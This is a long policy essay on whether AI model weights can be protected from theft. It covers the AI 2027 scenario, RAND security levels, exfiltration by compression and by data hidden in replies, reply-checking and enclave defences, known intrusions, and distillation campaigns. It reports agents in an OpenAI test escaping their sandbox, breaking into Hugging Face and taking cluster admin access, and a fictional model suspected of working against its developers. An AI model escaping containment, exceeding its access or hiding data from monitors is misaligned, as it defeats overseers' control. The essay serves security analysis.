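The thief most likely to succeed is a powerful state, which will probably keep the weights to itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in a fictional scenario based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. In mid-2026, an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China's leaders want OpenBrain's weights but think they may get only one chance to steal them, because OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft. They must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

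They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Only a small circle knows Agent-2's full abilities, including a few dozen American officials and, without OpenBrain's knowledge, many Chinese spies. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails.

By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute against OpenBrain's 20 percent, and DeepCent is progressing at about half OpenBrain's pace. It has also lost its last spy and must now train its own models. The theft has strengthened a second power without letting it catch up, and it has given nobody else access to anything. Within the United States, a leaked memo does more to check OpenBrain than the stolen weights did. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to a newspaper, and the American public hears for the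 first time of Agent-4, the company's most advanced model. Congress then issues subpoenas.

The story has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox, writing about its sequel, describe as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. It shows how theft can succeed completely and still leave power concentrated. It can't show that theft would fail as a check, because its writers chose what happened.

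Two holders may still be better than one, because a second superpower with comparable AI could stop the first from dominating the world, even if this did nothing for the citizens of either country. But if an authoritarian government steals a model, its rulers, who already face few checks, can retrain their copy to obey orders that the original would refuse. The theft could then make power less concentrated among countries but more concentrated within the country that stole the model.

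Competition can limit how exclusive a model's capabilities are, even without theft. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American rivals. China steals Agent-2 in this scenario too, but several American companies have comparable models anyway.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend theft as a remedy. Its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly over perhaps a decade, partly to avoid concentrating power. It would spread AI through a treaty, which can include inspections and safety rules.

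### Copies in the hands of terrorists

A stolen or leaked model runs without its developer's safeguards and monitoring. In *AI 2027*, for example, users can't trick the model Agent-3-mini into helping with weapons while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. But after an outside tester retrains it on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs detailed instructions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for keeping weights from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group advised by a capable model could do far more harm, especially with a contagious disease.

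Supporters of wide access reply that defenders would have the same AI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this argument for technologies that favor defense, which they think should spread widely. They doubt it for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They also doubt it for power grids and water systems. Operators of these systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't interrupt service, and an attacker has to find only one such flaw.

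The danger that someone will use the model to build a weapon is a serious objection to leaks and to theft by criminals. A group that wants instructions for a weapon needs to run the model only briefly, so a shortage of chips offers little protection. The objection is weaker when a major state steals the weights and guards them well, since such states already have the expertise to build terrible weapons.

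*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closer to the unintended-check argument when it discusses great powers. Its central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on power through AI, and that knowing this should deter states from trying. The paper ranks hostile acts from spying up to missile strikes on data centers, and places stealing weights one step above ordinary spying, alongside secretly degrading a training run.

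Unlike theft, sabotaging a rival's training run prevents a monopoly without creating another copy of a dangerous model, which could itself be stolen. But the rival may mistake covert sabotage for the start of a larger attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which actions they would respond to and how. They reject both the open release of dangerous models and a single government project aimed at supremacy. They want the major powers to hold one another in check and jointly deny the technology to everyone they consider irresponsible.

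### Whether the fear of theft slows a race or speeds it up

Jordan's argument implies that a developer will hurry less if it expects to lose its model, but in *AI 2027* the theft has the opposite effect. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. Later it requires security clearances, and OpenBrain dismisses some employees who worry about AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. When the remaining safety researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4, which they suspect of working against its developers, others reply that DeepCent is two months behind and a pause could give China the lead.

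A theft makes it harder for the leader to pause. Suppose the leader needs six months at full speed to build a decisive model, and a rival without stolen weights needs 18. The leader can spend almost a year on safety tests and still finish first. If the rival steals the leader's current model and can then finish in 12 months, the leader has less than six months for tests. The leader also has to guess how fast the rival is moving. If it thinks the rival might finish in five months, it may decide that it has no time for tests.

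The effect depends on when the theft happens. Before an expensive project begins, the prospect of theft may deter some investors. Once two countries are racing, the main effect of a theft is that the leader learns its rival is closer than it thought.

Theft could still calm a race if each side fears that the other has something much better. A government that has copied its rival's best model no longer has to imagine the worst. But it could learn the same thing from an inspection or an ordinary spy without acquiring the model, just as a country can count its rival's missiles without acquiring them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and report only whether it was breaking an agreement, without revealing its secrets.

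A theft that led to an attack could also concentrate power further. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people resist preparing for a disaster but are eager to react, and perhaps overreact, after one. Leicht's account of how governments tighten control suggests they might respond by restricting more of the best AI to fewer people.

### Publishing weights on purpose

Developers can spread access to AI without theft by releasing model weights openly. On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies and investors published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights. The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organized the letter and that by early August it had 235 signers, including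 OpenAI, which joined late, but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that open weights create competition, which stops the gains from AI from ending up "in a few hands". It also argues against relying only on closed models, because intruders can breach them and steal the weights, and a few such models would become single points of failure. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights they release, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

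Dario Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed that they widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favors defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the population would take years.

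Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military supremacy or repression. He wrote that whether that government publishes weights is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

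Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They also disagree less than the publicity suggested. The letter doesn't call for publishing models that could help kill millions of people, and Amodei doesn't want to ban open models that lack that capability.

Deliberate release is safer than theft in several ways, but it is a weaker check on whoever has the very best model:

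| How access spreads | Who gets it | Is it the best model? | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a strong state | One government | Often | Whatever the thief chooses |
| Public leak | Anyone with enough chips | Possibly | None after the leak |
| Deliberate release | Anyone with enough chips | Seldom | Tests before release, but no recall |
| Supervised sharing | Chosen auditors, officials and companies | Yes, if the holder is honest | Monitoring, and access can end |

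A developer can publish some of its weights and keep its strongest model closed, as Meta does. This spreads the business of AI more widely, but the few people with access to the unreleased model keep their advantage. A thief might remove that advantage by stealing the model, but its developer might not have finished testing it.

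## Whether weights can be protected from a determined thief

Each of the five views depends partly on how hard weights are to steal. A competent company can keep amateurs out. People disagree about whether it can stop criminal groups, employees and, above all, the intelligence services of leading states, whose abilities outsiders can judge only in part. The most detailed public study is still RAND's from 2024, based on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers.

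### Attackers and security levels

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights and sorted them into nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or finding a forgotten, unguarded copy. Others go through the developer's suppliers or use the model itself, as distillation does. The largest group has seven entries and covers physical access, from planting a device in an office to seizing the building with soldiers. Five more rely on people, through bribery, blackmail or getting an agent hired. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38, though not necessarily against AI companies.

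Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee, or to an intruder who finds a second copy on a poorly protected machine.

The experts also judged how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND then defined a security level to match each class:

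| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defense |
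| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption even while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, equipment only from extremely reliable sources, eight layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Higher levels require more layers of defense because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so the developer has to assume that some defenses will fail. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest, an attacker would get through two layers 9 percent of the time, four layers 0.8 percent and eight layers less than 0.01 percent. Independence is hard to arrange, however, and all eight layers could fail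 together if one administrator has authority over them.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

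The study gives several reasons to think that estimates of the threat are too low. For example, security analysts sometimes ask what an attack would cost, such as $500,000 to find a suitable flaw in a web browser, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws pays much less for each extra attack. The study also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its powers against companies at home.

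### Why the size of the file helps

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out. The download of Kimi K3, the large open model described earlier, is 1.56 terabytes, whereas a language model's normal output is text, at about four bytes a token. A group of servers that writes 10 billion tokens a day needs to send out only 40 gigabytes. If the operator restricts the connection to that amount, the time needed for a theft is

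days = size of the file ÷ (outgoing data per day × share the thief can use)

For K3 this gives 1,560 ÷ 40, or 39 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection and customers get no answers. A thief who can use only 1 percent of it without attracting attention needs more than ten years. This delay is the defender's main advantage, and it is unusual because a list of passwords or a page of chip designs is small enough to send in a single message.

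Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about the idea a year earlier. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

Limiting outgoing traffic is difficult partly because a large service sends out so much text. In March 2026, OpenAI's service for developers was handling 20 trillion tokens a day, or about 80 terabytes, some of it customers' prompts. That is fifty times the size of K3, so a limit on the company's total traffic would be useless. The limits have to apply to small groups of servers, and a thief who controls many groups could take a piece of the file from each. The developer also needs a fast connection to send the weights to new data centers, and that connection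 needs its own protection. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

Models that produce sound and video weaken the defense further. Ten pages of text, a plausible day's use for one customer, take up about 30 kilobytes. Half an hour of speech at telephone quality takes up nearly 500 times as much, so a thief has far more data in which to hide pieces of the file.

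### How far compression shortens the transfer

The thief can also shrink the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much this helps. They assumed that the intruder already controls a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access and must smuggle them out in replies to fake customer accounts. The operator has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, so the chance of finishing a transfer that takes T days is

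(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1 percent chance of detection each day, a 200-day transfer succeeds 13 percent of the time. If the thief shrinks the file to one-sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes 12.5 days and succeeds 88 percent of the time.

Engineers who compress models for everyday use usually stop at about a quarter of the original size, because the compressed model still has to run quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights much further, because the model doesn't have to run until after it has been transferred. Brown and colleagues did this, then repaired the damage with a little more training. They report that thieves could shrink models 16 to 100 times this way with little loss, which would cut some thefts from months to days.

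Their best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens of text, about 0.014 percent of its original training data. It lost only 1.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. A model with random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed file. If the same proportion of training were enough for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the repair would cost about $17,000 to $80,000 at the chip prices used earlier.

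Compression worked less well on a model with 7 billion weights. At 1.52 bits per weight, it scored 48.5 on the exam, compared with 34 using a leading standard method and the roughly 70 its developer reported for the original. Brown and colleagues repaired this model with much less text, only 50 million tokens. They suggest that Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights, might be compressed by a factor of 160, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of a repaired model.

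Frontier models may also shrink less than these figures imply. K3's weights already come in a 4-bit format, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the download from 1.56 terabytes to about 0.4, a factor of only 3.9. It is unknown whether a thief could compress such a model further without ruining it.

Brown and colleagues examined three defenses. A developer can make the weights harder to steal by training the model to be less compressible or by changing the weights periodically. The developer can also put a hidden watermark in the weights to identify a stolen copy later. The researchers prefer the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. But it only helps someone who can examine the copy, and an intelligence service that runs the model in its own data center will not allow that.

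### Checking replies for hidden data

A developer can also make it harder to hide data in a model's replies by generating them again on a second computer and comparing the tokens. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a number called a seed. Given the same weights, prompt and seed, the second computer should pick almost exactly the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in a reply has to change some of those tokens.

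*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed on this basis. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculations and estimates how likely it is that each token was generated without tampering. The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between chips can occasionally change which token is chosen. The researchers measured how much variation to expect without tampering, then calculated how much information an intruder could still hide within it.

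Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the capacity for hidden data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a one-terabyte model that would otherwise leak in about a day takes more than 200 days. They point out that by then the model may no longer be worth having.

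The two papers pull in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on how much text the servers send out. For K3, the formula gives these times:

| Thief's situation | 10 billion tokens a day | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size file, no checking | 39 days | 4 days | 9 hours |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, no checking | 10 days | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Full-size file, with checking | 21 years | 2 years | 78 days |
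| Compressed, with checking | 5.5 years | 200 days | 20 days |

The rows without checking assume the thief can use all the outgoing data, so they are the fastest possible cases. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. A theft that takes 200 days would barely narrow that gap, while one that takes 20 days would nearly close it. A developer that relies on this defense therefore has to keep its servers in small, separately limited groups, even though pooling them would be more convenient.

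Checking replies requires chips for the trusted server, although the server can check a finished reply several times faster than the model wrote it. False alarms could also be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, so a billion checks would produce either 10 million false alarms or 100,000. The method fails if the intruder also controls the checking server, and it protects only against theft through the model's replies. Its designers present it as a step from SL3 to SL4, and one of them works at Anthropic.

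### Secure hardware

Encryption protects a file in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the server at that moment can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip decrypt the weights inside a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the server's administrator can't read. Before the developer sends the key, the chip proves that it is genuine and is running the approved program. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, though in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for everyday use with large models.

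Researchers have broken enclaves more than once. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted protected data from Intel's enclaves through a flaw in how the processors executed instructions before knowing whether they were needed, and Intel issued fixes. In October 2025, another team published TEE.fail, an attack on newer Intel and AMD enclaves. It requires physical access to the server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000. It also let the team fake the proof of genuineness that Nvidia's protected AI chips rely on. The chip makers say enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks.

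Enclaves are therefore a better defense against a distant hacker than against someone inside the building. This is a problem for a developer that rents another company's data center, because it wants an enclave partly to avoid trusting that company's staff. An enclave also can't protect the weights if the approved program has a flaw that leaks them.

RAND recommended developing a stronger protection, modeled on the hardware security modules in which banks keep cryptographic keys. A bank's module does calculations with a key but has no command for exporting it. A module for weights would likewise accept prompts and return answers but offer no way to read the weights. It would be far harder to build because it would have to store terabytes instead of a tiny key and do the work of many AI chips.

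*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society thought the field should do. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. The case for both is that they are supposed to protect the weights even after an intruder has got in, while other defenses try to keep intruders away from the weights. But none of the six projects the experts considered most cost-effective was hardware. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, which suggests that the experts don't expect engineering to be enough.

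Gekker and colleagues also want governments to invest in security that no single company can justify commercially. A theft might harm the country more than the developer, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and two of the three own part of the company. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's recommendations on testing and audits, but it matters less for those on hardware.

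### Where developers stand

Developers describe in their safety policies which attackers they are preparing for, but outsiders have little way to check. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This is close to SL3, except that SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, it gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that no company could put in place alone, citing RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible.

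Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry and don't show which level Google has reached. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 lists its own security requirements without tying them to RAND's scale.

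Outside estimates of AI developers' security are not high. *AI 2027* placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, still working toward SL3. Gekker and colleagues wrote that AI companies, governments and large businesses had yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that the gap between the use of AI and readiness to secure it was widening. This evidence is limited, and security may have improved since some of it appeared, but it suggests that leading developers are around SL2 or SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to a determined state.

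### Known intrusions

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI, and The New York Times reported the breach only in July 2024.

In May 2026 attackers planted malicious code in free software that many companies use, and it compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers reached some of the company's internal source code, stole a few credentials and exposed the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that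 the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. Since they did reach source code, OpenAI must have meant something more valuable.

Two months later, OpenAI's own models were the intruders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work on. They were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and by July 19 had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no theft of weights. It then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to its weights in general.

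The agents started with computers that OpenAI had given them, so they were more like dishonest employees than outside hackers. They also had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. Even so, the episode is discouraging for defenders. One team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but nearly eight weeks passed before an alert led investigators to the full extent of their activity. That would have been enough time for a patient thief in the same position to make several of the transfers in the table above.

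It also complicates the security levels. In 2024, mainly states had a supply of undiscovered software flaws, but the agents found several by themselves. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon. A criminal group running such models may then attack as only a state could before, and SL3 might no longer stop it. Developers can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but they have to repair all the important ones.

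The one recent case in which intruders reached weights involved a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on October 6, someone misused the company's internal credentials. In the second, on October 24, attackers got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks found that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, instead links the datasets and other AI-related data to the second breach.

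林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險* that the incomplete models included weights. Fireworks at first detected no unauthorized access to customers' models and corrected that finding only in November, after a forensic investigation. The attackers appear to have wanted money. 林 links them to a trade in stolen access to language models, in which criminals run up computing bills on other people's accounts. They may not have cared about the weights, and part of a model is usually worth far less than the whole. But the case shows that a developer's security can become irrelevant once its files are on someone else's machines.

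Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a closed frontier model's full weights. The closest case may be from January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model online. The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

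### What SL5 would cost

At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, in a room from which even authorized staff can't take large amounts of data. Security comes before keeping the service running, so an engineer can't plug in an outside device even to diagnose a critical system that has broken. Every request has to take as long as the slowest, because the time a model takes to answer can reveal information. The developer must make its own hardware and software or buy them from a few exceptionally trusted suppliers.

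The developer would also have to protect the weights this way everywhere it uses them, including in training, research and the service it sells. Some of RAND's experts said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software for using the weights without copying them would ease the conflict between security and research, because researchers could run experiments on a model without being able to read its weights.

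Some of these changes would take years, since they affect how companies build data centers. The SL5 Task Force, a group directed by Lisa Thiergart, is working on designs in advance so that developers could adopt them faster when they need to.

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a developer down, but OpenAI's response to the July incident gives some idea of the expense and delay that much smaller changes cause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research", although part of the delay was for work on the models' behavior.

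If SL5 slowed research by 20 percent, the developer would lose about 2.4 months of progress each year, a third of a seven-month lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, and SL5 prevented theft completely, the delay would be worth it only if the yearly risk of theft without SL5 were above about one in three. This calculation leaves out the harm that a thief could do with the model, which falls mostly on other people and is the main reason for governments to require more security than a developer would choose. SL5 would also no longer reduce the lead if competitors had to meet the same standard.

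### What would settle the question

The most direct test is to pay skilled people to try to steal the weights. RAND asks for this from SL3 upward, using well-funded outside teams that know the system's design and can act as an insider. If developers published the results, outsiders could judge their defenses by more than a list of security measures. A single success would prove that a thief could get in, but failures are weaker evidence, because even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. A hired team also lacks some of a leading state's advantages, such as years to keep trying or agents inside the developer's suppliers.

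Developers can also look for thefts that have already happened. A decoy file that no employee has reason to open will expose an intruder who tries to copy it, and SL3 requires such traps. A watermark could identify a stolen model if it became public. Both would catch careless thieves more often than careful ones.

Governments probably know more than anyone else about stolen weights, since their spies may have seen what rival services possess. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about incidents as the second-highest priority. But an agency that reveals a theft may also reveal how it found out, and it may prefer to keep watching the thief. If a state has already stolen a frontier model, the public might find out only when the model is too old to matter.

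## How close distillation comes to copying a model

Rivals can use the answers a developer sells to distill its model, even if nobody steals the weights. The result is a different model, with its own weights, that shares some of the original's abilities. Distillation requires only customer accounts, while stealing well-guarded weights may require an intelligence service, so keeping the weights secret is much less useful if distillation gives nearly the same result as theft.

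### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a model called the student learns from answers supplied by another model, called the teacher. The first step is to collect prompts for the teacher to answer. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical collection has about a million prompts, and that finding good ones is now often the hardest part. The prompts have to cover the skill the rival wants, at a level where the student still has something to learn.

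The rival then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. The most valuable part is the reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. The answer to a math problem doesn't, by itself, show the student how to solve it. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers, so rivals look for ways to extract it. One way is to show the teacher a finished answer and ask it to imagine and write down the reasoning behind it.

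After discarding bad replies, the rival trains the student to predict the rest, token by token, just as in pretraining. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. For each token in the teacher's reply, the training software computes

loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. If the student gave the token a probability of 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. At 90 percent it is 0.1. Finally, the rival puts the student through reinforcement learning.

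The word "distillation" once meant something narrower. In a 2015 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student model to match all the probabilities that a teacher model assigned, not just its final choice. If the teacher gives "doctor" a 60 percent probability of being the next word, "nurse" 30 and "patient" 10, the student learns all three numbers at once. A customer sees only the chosen word. Lambert's February 2026 Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original method is therefore impossible through a commercial service. A thief who has the weights can use that method, and so can also distill the model better than any customer could.

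Distillation passes on habits and particular skills well, such as how to break a problem into steps, when to use a tool, and how to lay out a program. It can also pass on too much. Lambert thinks some Chinese models say they are Claude because they have learned clusters of words common in Claude's replies.

A student model learns only what the prompts bring out of its teacher, whereas a stolen weights file contains every ability of the model, including ones the thief doesn't know to ask about. The student also doesn't receive the teacher's training methods, and may not receive the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

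### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Early examples of distillation were small and public. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that distillation had since spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies short of chips because an American model answers a hard question once and a Chinese team can keep using the answer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes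 published work on distilling models without being detected, much of it by researchers with links to the Chinese military and defense industry.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together they had held more than 16 million exchanges with it:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
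|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

That is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's distillation while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched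 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Lambert estimates that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total was 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. That is 1 to 3 percent of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, but it is a lot for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price of GPT-6 Astra's output, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on its next model.

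On September 8, 2026, the U.S. National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and say that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of training a model, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

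CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

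The advisory and Anthropic's account are strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place, though neither side has opened its records to independent checking. How much the distillation helped is much less certain. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a company may collect millions of answers and find that they don't improve its model.

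### What the R1 students could do

The best public measurements come from a developer that distilled its own model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model, together with smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, which a customer of a closed model can't. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and the last column shows how much of R1's margin over guessing each student achieved:

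| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of R1's margin on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

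The largest student came close to R1 despite being much smaller. The table understates the difference in size, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, probably because GPQA requires more factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. The Qwen models had some of these abilities before DeepSeek trained them on R1's output, so the last column overstates what they learned from R1.

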